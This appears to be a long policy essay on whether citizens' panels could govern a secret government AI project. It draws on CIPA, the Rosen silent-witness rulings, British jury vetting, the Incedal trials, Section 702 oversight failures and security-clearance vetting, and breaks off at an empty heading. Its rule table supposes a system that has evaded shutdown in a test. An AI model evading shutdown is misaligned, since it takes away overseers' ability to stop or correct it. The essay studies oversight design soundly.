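The members of NICE's Citizens Council never saw a drug company's confidential data, and NICE could reject their advice. Jurors in criminal trials, whom courts choose mostly at random, have much more power because the government generally has to accept an acquittal. In a few trials, jurors have also seen classified information, for example because prosecutors accused the defendant of leaking it. These juries are probably the closest existing thing to a cleared panel, although jurors don't need clearances.

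### How American courts prepare secret evidence

A defendant who knows government secrets can threaten to reveal them in court unless prosecutors drop the case, a tactic that American lawyers call "graymail". Congress responded in 1980 with the Classified Information Procedures Act, which lets the judge settle most arguments over secret evidence before the trial starts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024), the main steps are:

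1. The defence tells the court and the prosecution in writing which classified information it expects to reveal.
2. The government can ask for a hearing on that information. The judge must hold it in private if the US Attorney General certifies that a public hearing might disclose secrets.
3. The judge rules on each item in writing, and excludes those that are irrelevant or otherwise inadmissible.
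4. For an item that the judge admits, the government can propose a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the item would tend to prove. The judge must accept the substitute if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
5. If the judge rejects the substitute, the government can still refuse to disclose the item. The judge must then dismiss the charges, unless that would not serve the interests of justice. In that case the judge gives the defendant some other relief, such as a ruling against the government on the point in question.
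6. The trial begins, and jurors normally see the same substitutes as the public.

Suppose an intercepted phone call proves that the defendant was in Vienna on a certain day. The government could admit that he was there without revealing that it had intercepted the call. But if his lawyers wanted to show that he had sounded frightened, the admission would not help them, and the judge might insist on a fuller summary.

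The judge cannot rule that the government was wrong to classify something. The Act still discourages excessive secrecy, because the government may lose its case if it withholds too much.

Organisers of a citizens' panel whose members lack clearances could give them summaries in place of classified material, as courts do. An independent person would compare each summary with the original and ask whether members could judge the issue about as well from the summary. Courts already require summaries to be worded neutrally and not to favour the government.

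However, when the prosecution hands over evidence before the trial, the judge may approve a redacted version without hearing from the defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016). The judge then has to guess how the defence would have used the missing part. An independent reviewer would have the same problem unless a critic of the project could read the originals too.

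Defence lawyers generally need security clearances to see classified evidence. Jurors are exempt, and the court security rules do not require anyone to investigate them.

### The silent witness rule

In a Virginia case, the government wanted to show jurors classified evidence that the public could not see. Prosecutors had accused Steven Rosen and Keith Weissman, who had worked for the pro-Israel lobby group AIPAC, of conspiring to pass national defence information to colleagues, journalists and foreign officials. Two central questions for the jury were whether the government closely guarded this information and whether its release could harm national security.

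The government proposed wide use of the "silent witness rule", under which a witness directs jurors to a passage in a classified document instead of reading it aloud. The judge, T.S. Ellis, rejected the plan in the District Court, E.D. Virginia's *United States v. Rosen* (2007):

| Part of the plan | What jurors would get | What the public would get | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified documents | The full text, on paper or a private screen | A version without the secrets | Rejected |
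| Testimony about the documents | Codes such as "Country A", with a key | The codes alone | Rejected |
| Recorded conversations | The whole recording, over headphones | Static in place of the secret parts | Rejected |
| Duty of silence | An instruction never to reveal the secrets | Not applicable | Rejected as unfair to the defendants |
| Ordinary summaries and redactions | The same version as the public | The same version as the jurors | Left for a closed hearing |

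Ellis thought the plan would cripple the defence. The defendants wanted to show that newspapers had already printed much the same information, so their lawyers needed to ask witnesses exactly how a secret document differed from an article. This would be hard if they had to refer to "the fact on page 10 about Country A's activities in Country B". Ellis also expected jurors to get confused because the codes would change from one allegation to the next. Monaco, for example, might be Country A in one and Country B in another.

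He objected to the duty of silence for a different reason. If a judge tells jurors to guard a document for life, they will probably conclude that it contains a real secret, which was one of the things this jury had to decide. Members of a cleared panel might likewise give a briefing too much credit because it is marked "top secret".

Ellis also held that the plan in effect closed much of the trial, even though the public could sit in the courtroom, and that the government had not shown what specific harm an open trial would do. He found it hard to believe that the information needed rigorous protection if the government was willing to show it to jurors and witnesses without clearances. This last argument is less convincing, because showing a document to 12 people under a court order is much less risky than publishing it. But the argument might make a government more reluctant to show citizens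 anything secret, in case a court later treated the disclosure as a sign that the material was harmless.

The government then made a narrower request. After eleven days of closed hearings, a second opinion from the federal district court in eastern Virginia, also called *United States v. Rosen* (2007), allowed limited use of the rule. The government had to show that it had an overriding reason for secrecy, that it was hiding no more than necessary, that no reasonable alternative existed, and that the defendants could still defend themselves about as well as in an open trial.

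The amount of hidden evidence fell sharply. The government first wanted to use the rule for 36 documents and 18 minutes 24 seconds of recordings. Its second request covered one document and 6 minutes 45 seconds of recordings. Ellis approved 4 minutes 6 seconds, or about 1.6 per cent of more than four hours of recordings. The government made much of the reduction itself, once it knew it would have to justify each item. Officials briefing a citizens' panel might also find they could release more than they first thought if an independent judge made them justify every deletion.

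Even the approved codes might not have protected the secrets. Ellis noted that a witness who spoke of "Country A" might also have to describe his job, and if he said he worked on policy towards a particular country, the public could guess which country he meant. This was never tested, because prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009, before any jury heard the case.

### Checks on British jurors

In England and Wales, the government can check jurors' backgrounds before they hear secret evidence. The Attorney General's *Jury vetting* (2012) allows these "authorised checks" in national security cases where the court is likely to hear some evidence in private. It also allows them in terrorism and security cases where a juror's extreme beliefs could prevent a fair trial.

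The police or the prosecutor refers a case to the Director of Public Prosecutions, who applies for permission to the Attorney General, a government minister who must decide personally. Officials can then search police records and, if necessary, those of MI5, the domestic security service. They may make wider inquiries only to confirm the identity of someone about whom the records raise serious doubts. These checks are much less thorough than the vetting a security clearance normally requires.

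If the search finds a strong reason to think that someone might leak, give in to pressure or judge the case unfairly, the prosecution can ask that person to "stand by", which removes them from the jury. It does not have to give a reason, but it must again get the Attorney General's personal approval. Defendants could also remove jurors without giving a reason until Parliament abolished that right in 1988.

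Few cases involved such checks in the years for which ministers gave figures. Hansard's *Jury vetting* lists 32 checks between September 1975 and March 1980, ten of them in 1976. New guidelines then narrowed the range of cases in which checks could be made, and prosecutors made only two applications in the following year (Hansard, 1981). By February 1985, the Attorney General had received five reports on the use of checks under these guidelines (Hansard, 1985). The reports named ten jurors. The prosecution challenged three of them and the defence challenged one. These figures are four decades old, so they do not show how often such checks are made now.

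One objection to the checks is that a government could use them to get a jury that favours its side. The MP Bob Cryer complained in Hansard (1979) that the checks diminished the right to trial by jury. In *Subduing the jury* (London Review of Books), the historian E.P. Thompson distinguished vetting a jury from packing it, but warned that vetting might prepare the way for packing.

Ministers answered that they were looking for people who could not be trusted with secrets, and that ordinary political views did not count. In 1985 the Attorney General told Parliament that belonging to a particular political party, to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament or to the National Council for Civil Liberties was not a ground for challenging a juror. A year later he said it was "essential" for the security service to be able to check jurors in cases with the most sensitive evidence. The Court of Appeal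 has also upheld the practice, according to *Jury Vetting*, the Crown Prosecution Service's current guidance.

The government's record made these assurances harder to accept. According to the University of Warwick's *The ABC Trial*, it took the prosecution of two journalists and a former signals intelligence operator to force an Attorney General to admit that the authorities had secretly vetted the jury. Guidelines published in 1978 then mentioned checks by the police but not those by the security service, an omission that stood for more than seven years. In Hansard (1986), the Attorney General expressed regret for the misleading impression, which he said was inadvertent.

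A vetted jury can still defy the government. In 1985 prosecutors tried Clive Ponting, a civil servant who had leaked documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. According to Scottish Legal News' *Clive Ponting’s timely legal legacy*, the judge essentially directed the jury to convict him, but the jurors acquitted him. A jury chosen for its loyalty probably wouldn't have acquitted him, though one acquittal doesn't prove that vetting is neutral.

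### The trials of Erol Incedal

In October 2013 police stopped a car near Tower Bridge in London and found a bomb-making manual on memory cards hidden in the phone cases of the two men inside. Both were charged with possessing it, and one of them, a law student called Erol Incedal, was also charged with preparing acts of terrorism. Prosecutors wanted to hold the whole trial in secret and withhold the defendants' names, and the home and foreign secretaries signed certificates in support. The trial judge agreed, and media organisations appealed.

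In *Guardian News and Media Ltd & Ors v E Incedal* (2014), the Court of Appeal named the defendants but kept the core of the trial private. The judges said there was at least a serious possibility that prosecutors would abandon the case if they had to present everything in public. They also held that a private trial limits open justice without denying the defendant natural justice, because he still has the right to know the full case against him and challenge it.

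The Court of Appeal's *Guardian News and Media Ltd Order* (2014) and the account of a journalist who attended, Cobain, in *The secret trial of Erol Incedal*, describe three kinds of session. The jury was present at all of them:

| Session | Who could attend besides the jury | What the media could report |
|---|---|---|
| Open, including the charges, part of the prosecution's opening speech and the verdicts | Anyone | Everything |
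| Private | Up to ten accredited journalists | Nothing unless the judge later allowed it |
| Fully secret | No journalists or members of the public | Nothing, ever |

The judge warned the jurors that they could go to prison for up to two years for contempt of court if they told anyone what they had heard in secret. He also told them that the evidence from the fully secret sessions would never become public. Those sessions took up more than a third of the prosecution's case, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

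The journalists worked under closer supervision. They had to hand over their phones before each private session and their notebooks after it, and the police locked the notebooks in a safe. The judge barred them from writing notes from memory outside the court. They could discuss the case with their own lawyers only behind a closed door where nobody could overhear, and without taking notes.

The first jury convicted Incedal of possessing the manual but could not agree on the terrorism charge. At a retrial, a second jury under the same warnings acquitted him of that charge. Cobain writes that the acquittal did not greatly surprise the journalists who had heard the private evidence, but they were not allowed to tell their readers why. This suggests that the jurors had sensible reasons, though the public has to take the journalists' word for it. The BBC's *Secret trial* pointed out that people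 outside the court could not tell how strong the evidence was or whether they had heard Incedal's real defence.

The restrictions stayed in place after the trial. *Press restrictions may continue after trial in the interests of national security* (Hollis, 2016) explains that the Court of Appeal rejected another media challenge and gave its detailed reasons in a closed annex. The court accepted that the press could not act as a watchdog in this case, and left public accountability to the Intelligence and Security Committee. It also advised courts to "hesitate long and hard" before admitting journalists on such terms again, because of the effect on the running of the trial.

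In 2024, another judge admitted up to three journalists to the private sessions of the trial of Daniel Khalife, a former soldier accused of collecting information for Iran (*R -v- Daniel Khalife*, Crown Court at Woolwich). Prosecutors had argued that jurors had to see the classified exhibits to decide the facts, but that journalists did not. The judge considered admitting a few journalists compatible with security, provided that they, like the jurors, kept the evidence confidential for life unless the court released them from that duty.

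### Leaks by jurors

No juror in any of these cases is known to have leaked secret evidence. In the Incedal trials, the police wrongly suspected the journalists. A detective accused one of smuggling out a second set of notes, which turned out to be a crossword. Officers threatened to arrest another for removing notes, although he had not been in court.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only a small number of juries have heard such material, and a juror who told a spouse or a foreign agent about it might never be found out. Jurors in ordinary trials sometimes talk. English courts tell them not to discuss a case even with their families, as the judgment in *HM Attorney General v Kasim Davey and Joseph Beard* records. The foreman in *AG v Seckerson and Another* (2009) nevertheless told *The Times* that the prosecution of a childminder over a baby's death should never have reached court.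 He presumably spoke out because he thought the case unjust, and a member of a panel on secret AI could easily feel the same way about a dangerous project.

### From verdicts to policy

A jury can work with secrets partly because its question is narrow. Jurors in the Incedal trials had to decide only whether prosecutors had proved two charges against one man, not how Britain should fight terrorism. The judge could also use the charges to determine which secrets were relevant. If a panel had to decide how much risk of losing control of an AI system is acceptable, almost any fact about the project might matter, and a judge could not determine relevance as easily. The jury is a better model for a panel that decides whether a project has broken an existing rule, such as a ban on deploying a system before it passes a certain test.

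In a trial, the defendant also has a strong interest in challenging the government's evidence. An expert in war studies argued for Khalife's defence that the classified exhibits would be of limited use to an enemy. He reported that one was out of date and that a later version was freely available online. After a check, the prosecution stopped asking for a private hearing on that document. The jurors would probably not have discovered this themselves. A policy panel has no defendant, so organisers would have to appoint people to argue against the project and give them the same access to secrets as the project's staff.

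In a trial, the judge who controls the evidence works for neither side, whereas officials on a secret project would probably choose the panel's briefing material themselves. An independent judge could choose it instead, but would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a summary of a test left out the important part.

Governments put up with the difficulties of showing jurors classified evidence because they need a jury to get a conviction. If they refuse to show enough evidence, they may have to let the defendant go. An AI project can carry on without a panel's answer, so its managers would lose nothing by withholding a document. A law could give them a similar incentive to share evidence by forbidding the project to take a particular step until the panel had seen the evidence and agreed.

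The duty of silence would be harder to copy. A jury can announce its decision in a word or two without explaining it, so the second jury could acquit Incedal of the terrorism charge without anyone revealing why. A panel that writes policy has to put its decision into rules, which people may misapply if they don't know the reasons behind them. The panel would also need to learn about new systems as the project built them, so its members might have to keep current secrets for years, whereas a jury hears about past events for a few weeks and then disbands.

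## Whether principles set in public can bind a secret AI project

A government could withhold classified information from a citizens' panel and ask it to decide only questions of value, such as aims and acceptable risk. The panel could publish its reasons, so the rest of the public wouldn't have to defer to it blindly. The problem is that officials would then apply the panel's principles to facts that only they can see.

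### Dividing the work

In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Xiyue (2026) separates four jobs an assembly might do. Xiyue argues that assemblies are best at deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values. The French Citizens' Convention for Climate did this when it turned a long-term emissions target into concrete proposals while weighing who should carry the burden.

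Xiyue would not ask an assembly to diagnose a technical incident, because incidents need quick answers from specialists and because sharing the details with a large group could be dangerous. Emergencies need speed too, but an assembly can set limits in advance on what officials may do during them and review afterwards whether the officials acted legitimately.

The post does not discuss secret government projects. If a government applied the scheme to one, citizens could still state values and set emergency limits, since they can do both in advance. They would find it much harder to review what officials did, because the danger of disclosure, which already rules out diagnosis, would also keep them from seeing the evidence. They would have to wait for declassification or rely on someone with access.

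Value judgements are also hard to separate from technical decisions. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, agree that people without expertise should not make technical decisions, but point out that choosing a system's goals, or even what data to collect, can involve many value judgements. On a secret project, officials could keep an awkward choice away from the panel by calling it a technical decision.

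### What citizens could settle in the open

Landemore suggests asking the public what AI should never be allowed to do, who should govern it and according to what principles. Nobody needs a clearance to answer. The rules in this table are invented, but they show how specific the answers could be:

| Parameter | A rule citizens could write | What the project's staff would still decide |
|---|---|---|
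| Whom the system obeys | It takes orders only from officials named in law, and major orders need two of them | How it checks who is giving the order |
| Forbidden uses | It must not help officials evade courts or elections | Which requests amount to evasion |
| Acceptable risk | Work stops if the estimated yearly chance of losing control exceeds 1 in 10,000 | The estimate |
| Who may change the rules | Only a new panel or the legislature, by a public vote | Nothing |

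Secrecy hardly affects the rule about who may change the rules. The risk limit is much more vulnerable, because staff who want to continue the project could produce a lower estimate of the risk. NICE's limit on the cost of treatments had the same weakness, because companies supplied the figures, but independent academics reviewed them.

Citizens could also decide whether the government should build such a system at all. Lazar and Pascal argue in *AGI and Democracy* (2023) that debate about guardrails leaves out this question, and that a democracy should choose AGI deliberately or not pursue it. A panel could answer this before a project began. If a secret project were already under way, the government might ask citizens how to govern a supposedly hypothetical system that its engineers were already building.

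### One principle from the panel to the machine

Take the principle that the system must not help officials evade courts or elections. Almost everyone would agree with it, which is a reason to ask what it would mean in practice. It might pass through these steps:

1. The panel tests the wording on cases. Members would probably let a minister ask for the best arguments for an appeal, and forbid a request for help in hiding emails from a judge. They might disagree about a request to choose polling stations for closure to save money, if most of the stations were in opposition areas. They vote on such cases and publish the answers with the principle.
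2. Lawyers turn it into a legal rule: no official may use the system to hide evidence from a court, disobey a court order, or unlawfully prevent, delay or falsify an election. The rule also has to name a penalty and the people who are liable.
3. Engineers write a training text, such as "Choose the response that gives officials the least help in hiding evidence from a court". Anthropic's researchers reworded the public's statements in a similar way in 2023.
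4. Testers send the system thousands of requests, including disguised ones, and count how often it helps.
5. Lawyers and the panel agree on exceptions. American prosecutors may lawfully withhold some classified evidence from a defendant if a judge approves, so a system with no exceptions might refuse legitimate work.

The test needs a value judgement of its own, because no number of tests can show that the system never fails. If it refuses every request in a random sample, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below a simple limit:

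highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of requests

After 3,000 refusals in a row, the upper limit on the share of such requests the system would help with is 0.1 per cent. If officials sent a million of them, the system could help with as many as 1,000. The panel could decide what rate is acceptable. The limit applies only to requests like those in the sample, and an official who wanted to cheat would try a different kind.

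The wording of the exception matters even more. "Unless a judge has approved it" leaves the decision with a court. "Except as authorised by law" would let the government's own lawyers decide, possibly in secret, what the law authorises, even though it sounds equally reasonable.

### Secret interpretation

American surveillance law shows how a public text can acquire a secret meaning. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant. The agencies also picked up many Americans' messages this way, which led to a long political fight over the rules for searching the data.

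Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, sees classified material as a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. In *FISA*, an April speech to the Senate, Wyden (2026) said that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy. The director of national intelligence had refused to make the interpretation public. Wyden could only put a classified explanation in a secure room and urge other senators to read it. He had argued in a March speech (Senator Wyden's office, 2026) that senators should not accept secret interpretations of laws they are voting on.

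Outsiders cannot judge how far this interpretation departs from the text, and Wyden is a long-standing critic of the programme. But his account still shows the danger for a panel. A project's lawyers could conclude that "election" means only a national election, or that advising on a delay is not "help". The system could then do what the panel had meant to forbid, while the wording of the principle on the government's website stayed the same.

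A law could guard against this by providing that no interpretation of the panel's rules takes effect until the government publishes it. Officials would object that legal opinions describe secret operations, but they could remove the operational facts and publish the legal conclusion, for instance that the rule does not cover local elections. If even the conclusion might reveal what the government was planning, officials should probably have to ask the panel or the legislature for an exception.

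### Facts that would have changed the vote

Officials can apply a principle faithfully and still defeat its purpose if the panel chose it without knowing an important fact. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that "in recent months" researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They are still withholding their methods and the exact dates.

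Suppose a panel had met that October to decide how long a secret project may keep quiet about a flaw in public encryption. If members believed that nobody else was likely to find such flaws soon, they might have allowed a year. Knowing about the discoveries would have given them a strong reason to set a shorter limit, because two companies had each found weaknesses within months and others might do the same. Both companies have since moved up the date for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that people who knew about the discoveries thought faster action was needed.

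The companies had good reasons for secrecy, since early discovery gives defenders time and publishing the methods would help attackers. Partial disclosure also caused confusion. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which the National Security Agency urged an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, while a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was, and Bitcoin plunged.

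A panel could make a bad rule even if no official lied to its members or hid evidence of wrongdoing. Officials acting in good faith could cause this just by keeping a secret that most people would want them to keep.

### Conditional rules

Citizens can avoid some of this problem by writing rules in the form "if the system can do A, then B is required". They can decide what should happen without knowing whether the system can do A, and somebody with access later checks which condition applies.

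Suppose three facts about a system are secret: whether it can break common encryption, whether it has evaded a shutdown in a test, and whether a rival state is close to matching it. Each has two possible answers, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. An imaginary panel might decide them like this:

| Breaks encryption | Has evaded shutdown | Rival is close | What the project must do |
|---|---|---|---|
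| No | No | No | Continue routine testing |
| No | No | Yes | Continue routine testing |
| Yes | No | No | Warn those who maintain the encryption within 30 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | Warn them within 7 days |
| No | Yes | No | Stop until an outside checker approves a fix |
| No | Yes | Yes | Stop, though the president may allow 30 days of confined testing |
| Yes | Yes | No | Stop until the checker approves a fix, and warn within 30 days |
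| Yes | Yes | Yes | Stop, with the same presidential exception, and warn within 7 days |

The panel could express all eight cases in four sentences, two about the system's abilities and two about how a close rival changes the answer. Ten unknown facts would produce 1,024 cases, so covering several cases with one sentence makes the method more practical than it looks. But members have to consider the facts together, because a panel that discussed each one separately would miss how they interact. In this example, a close rival makes no difference by itself, but combined with the system's abilities it shortens the time for a warning and loosens the stop rule.

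The choice of cases can itself give away a secret. Suppose foreign analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the system can break common encryption. They expect the government to ask the panel about this for certain if it can, and with a probability of 20 per cent if it cannot. When the question appears on the agenda, they can update their estimate:

new estimate = (0.10 × 1) ÷ (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.36

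The question has more than tripled their estimate, although nobody disclosed anything. If the government would have asked it in either case, the estimate stays at 10 per cent. The remedy is therefore for people without access to classified information to write a standard list of questions, and for the government to put the whole list to the panel whatever the truth is. The list could start with abilities that developers already say they test. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, say publicly that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so a question about encryption would reveal little.

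Carrying out a rule can also reveal a secret. The NSA cited private disclosures from AI companies when it called for faster upgrades, and observers immediately started guessing what the companies had found. If a panel requires a public warning whenever a system gains a certain ability, the warning reveals that the system has it. Sometimes people need the warning enough to justify this. In other cases, the panel could choose a response that outsiders won't notice, such as an extra inspection.

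No list will include every ability that matters, so the panel would need a default rule, for example that the project must pause and report to the checker if a system shows a dangerous ability that no other rule covers. Someone inside the project would still have to recognise the ability as dangerous and admit it.

### Compliance that nobody outside can check

In April 2024 Congress put some of the FBI's search procedures into law. These rules were as clear as any a citizens' panel could write. Agents who searched Section 702 data for an American's messages had to record their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department had to audit the searches.

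Four months later, the department's overseers learned that the FBI had a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody was counting, tracking or auditing as the law required, according to *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant requirement. The department reported deactivating the tool in early 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, gives a milder description of the tool, as a dropdown menu that let agents narrow their queries. Perhaps some agents did not consider narrowing a search to be a new search, in which case an unannounced choice of definition was enough to put many searches outside the rules.

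A 2026 staff report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, put the FBI's compliance with the newest search rules at 98.5 per cent. It also found that searches for Americans fell from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported. But Wyden told the Senate that the count had risen by more than a third in 2025. If both were using the same count, the 2024 figure must have been below about 5,600, and the whole fall happened in 2024, when the FBI was running the tool whose searches went uncounted. New rules also took effect that year, so much of the fall may be real. Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the number of searches made with this tool and their rate of violations "remain unknown".

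Even a few thousand missing searches could change the picture. Suppose the 98.5 per cent applied to all 7,400 counted searches, so that 7,289 followed the rules, and suppose there were another 5,000 uncounted searches without approval. The 5,000 is an invented figure:

compliance = 7,289 ÷ (7,400 + 5,000) ≈ 59 per cent

A secret AI project could truthfully report that its system had passed nearly all the tests on record. To judge that claim, a citizens' panel would need to know whether staff had left other tests, or other copies of the system, out of the record.

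The FBI case also gives some support to oversight from inside, because people with access discovered the problem and a court examined it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the court's redacted opinion in September 2025, about six months after the court issued it (ODNI, 2025).

On 17 March 2026 the surveillance court found further problems, reportedly with similar tools at the FBI, the NSA and the CIA, but its opinion remained secret. Publication was expected within 15 days, according to a letter that Senator Wyden read into the Congressional Record (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*). The Intercept (2026) reported that when Wyden told the Senate that the public needed to know about the opinion, the committee's chair warned of "consequences" for distorting classified material.

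The law required publication of the FISA Court opinion within 180 days. The government missed that deadline on 13 September, as Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*. Missing it did not stop the surveillance programme. On 24 November EPIC sued to get the opinion. Section 702 had lapsed by then, but surveillance could continue under the court's existing orders for up to a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*.

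### How much power the citizens would have

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for how much power an authority has handed over, which they call the Democracy Levels. They illustrate it with rules on AI persuasion. Applied to the principle about courts and elections, it looks like this:

| Level | What citizens control | What happens to the principle |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Officials write it themselves |
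| L1 | Advice | Citizens recommend it and officials interpret it as they wish |
| L2 | The exact text | It takes effect unless officials amend or veto it by a procedure set beforehand |
| L3 | The decision | Nobody can veto it, if it is feasible and within the panel's task |
| L4 | The decision, with an automatic start | A set event, such as a new model, also triggers a new panel |
| L5 | The system of panels | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold panels |

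Ovadya and colleagues reserve the word "binding" for L3 and above, and place a rule with a set procedure for overriding it at L2. Most public exercises on AI have not reached L2. Ovadya and colleagues place Meta's Community Forums at L1, and arguably Anthropic's 2023 experiment too. Anthropic could have reached L2 if it had fixed in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles. In its call for democratic inputs, OpenAI said its experiments were not "(at least for now) intended to be binding", as quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*.

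Ovadya and colleagues warn that giving uninformed participants more power may only commit everyone to a poor decision. They also treat the need for an emergency response as a reason for a lower level of power. Both points apply to citizens who cannot see the secrets, so an override makes sense for their panel. It protects the public from a mistaken rule, such as one requiring a year's silence about an encryption flaw that others are about to find.

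L4's automatic start would also be useful, even for a panel whose decisions officials can override. If a new panel had to meet whenever a system passed a certain capability test, officials could not prevent a panel by never calling one. A panel meeting for this reason might reveal that the system had passed, so panels could also meet on fixed dates. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a decision might bind for two years, which would also help because public opinion on AI changes quickly.

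A level describes how much power a panel has over a subject, but someone has to choose the subject. Lazar and Pascal argue that democratic input is different from democratic control, because whoever accepts the input sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. They were writing about companies, where they expected investors to prevail if their interests conflicted with the public's. A government project has no such investors, but its managers have rivals, as well as careers and a mission to protect. Those managers could let citizens decide how politely the system speaks but give them no power over its use in war. To have real control, the panel would need to be able to add questions, including whether the project should continue.

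### What would make the principles binding

A promise to a citizens' panel would not be enough to bind a secret AI project, because a later administration could drop it without breaking any law. President Trump's accord with AI companies is also voluntary. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

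The history of Section 702 suggests what a law for a secret project would need, though neither Xiyue nor Ovadya and colleagues draft one. The US Congress could pass a statute that gives the panel's text legal force and forbids the project to spend money on a restricted step until it has met the conditions. Interpretations would have no effect until they were published. The surveillance court's opinion stayed secret long after its deadline, so missed deadlines would need automatic consequences, such as the loss of permission to deploy a system. The statute could also require officials to swear that they had complied.

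Someone outside the project would have to check those claims. The checker would need clearances, technical staff and the right to choose which systems and records to inspect. An organisation that depends on the project for its budget or appointments would be a poor choice. The surveillance court is a useful precedent. According to PCLOB, outside advisers must now take part in all of the court's annual Section 702 proceedings, and a checker could likewise hear from a cleared critic of the project.

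The checker must also be free to tell the public that a breach has happened. Wyden knew about the secret interpretation but could not explain it to voters. A short notice naming only the rule the project broke would reveal much less than a technical report and still let journalists and legislators demand an answer. If the checker needed the government's permission to publish the notice, outsiders could not tell whether the lack of one meant that the project had complied or that the government had blocked it.

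The override should be public for the same reason. The president might suspend a rule by signing a notice that names the rule and expires after 30 days unless Congress extends it. The panel could decide in advance which rules nobody may suspend, as Xiyue proposes for emergencies, and the ban on evading courts and elections would be an obvious candidate. Officials would object that a rival might learn something from the notice, especially if the suspended rule concerned a single ability. In such cases, the statute could allow a short delay in publication if the checker and the courts were told immediately.

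Ovadya and colleagues ask whether an authority can bind itself technically as well as legally. A secret project could do this by requiring two digital keys to run the system outside its test site and giving one to the checker. Staff could not then deploy the system first and argue about the rule later. They might still copy the system or build another without the two-key lock, so the checker would also have to track the computers that could run either one.

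None of this would stop a later Congress from repealing the statute. Congress would have to do so by a public vote, and citizens chosen by lot have no good claim to prevent such a repeal.

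## What a panel of cleared citizens would involve

Citizens who decide only questions of value depend on someone else to check whether a secret project follows their rules. Members of a cleared panel could read the classified records themselves. Jurors are ordinary people who sometimes see secrets, but they serve for only one case. Members of a cleared panel would need to be chosen by lottery and have long-term access to a project that is still running.

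### From the lottery to the report

Suppose Congress wants 24 citizens to spend a year deciding when a secret project may deploy its systems. The process might go like this:

1. Congress defines the panel's task by law, and states that members need to know anything that bears on it. Otherwise officials could use the need-to-know rule to withhold almost everything.
2. Organisers write to thousands of households and explain the vetting. They draw 24 members and perhaps 16 alternates from the volunteers, with quotas for traits such as age and education.
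3. Investigators vet all 40 people. Meanwhile, the members take an open course on AI and question public witnesses.
4. Those who pass sign a secrecy agreement. Project staff and critics brief them in a secure room, where nobody may bring a phone and all notes go into a safe.
5. The members deliberate in the same room and vote on rules.
6. They write a classified report and a public one, and the government checks the public one for secrets.

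The law would also have to settle whether to publish members' names. If the names were public, journalists could look for ties to the project's contractors, but foreign intelligence services would know whom to approach. Organisers might publish a statistical profile of the panel at the start and the names at the end. This would protect members while they served but not afterwards, when they would still know the secrets.

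### What vetting requires

Under a 1995 order by President Clinton, only US citizens can hold a clearance, apart from narrow exceptions for foreigners with special expertise. Guidelines that the director of national intelligence issued in December 2016 list 13 grounds for concern, including close ties abroad, unpaid debts, illegal drug use, heavy drinking, criminal conduct and some psychological conditions. None of these automatically rules a person out, because officials also weigh how serious and recent the problem is and what they have done about it. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts rarely question a refusal.

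Vetting also takes months. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, projected an average of 146 days for high-risk cases, which include top secret clearances, and 82 days for moderate-risk ones in April to June 2026. The council wants to reduce these to 75 and 40 days. Employees of defence contractors wait longer, according to the trade website ClearanceJobs, which reported 243 days for a first top secret clearance: 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide.

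The 146-day average leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which matters more for a panel than for an employer. An agency that hires 24 people can put each one to work as soon as they are cleared, but the members of a panel have to start together. If each of the 24 members independently has a 10 per cent chance of being in the slowest tenth, there is about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^24) that at least one will be. Organisers would then have to wait for the late clearances or use alternates who had already been cleared.

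Older figures may understate how long the process took. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress, found that the agency responsible for about 95 per cent of background investigations had miscalculated its times from 2020 to 2024, making the process look faster than it was. The agency has since changed its method.

Members could learn about AI from public sources while they wait for clearance. About 80 per cent of workers undergoing vetting can already start their jobs before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026).

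Members' secrecy obligations would continue after the panel disbanded, because the standard American secrecy agreement binds a person for life unless the government releases them from it in writing. Agencies also run automated checks on the records of people who hold clearances, so members would be overseeing part of a government that was monitoring them. Someone independent of the project should decide what to do if a check raised a concern about a member.

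### Whom vetting would exclude

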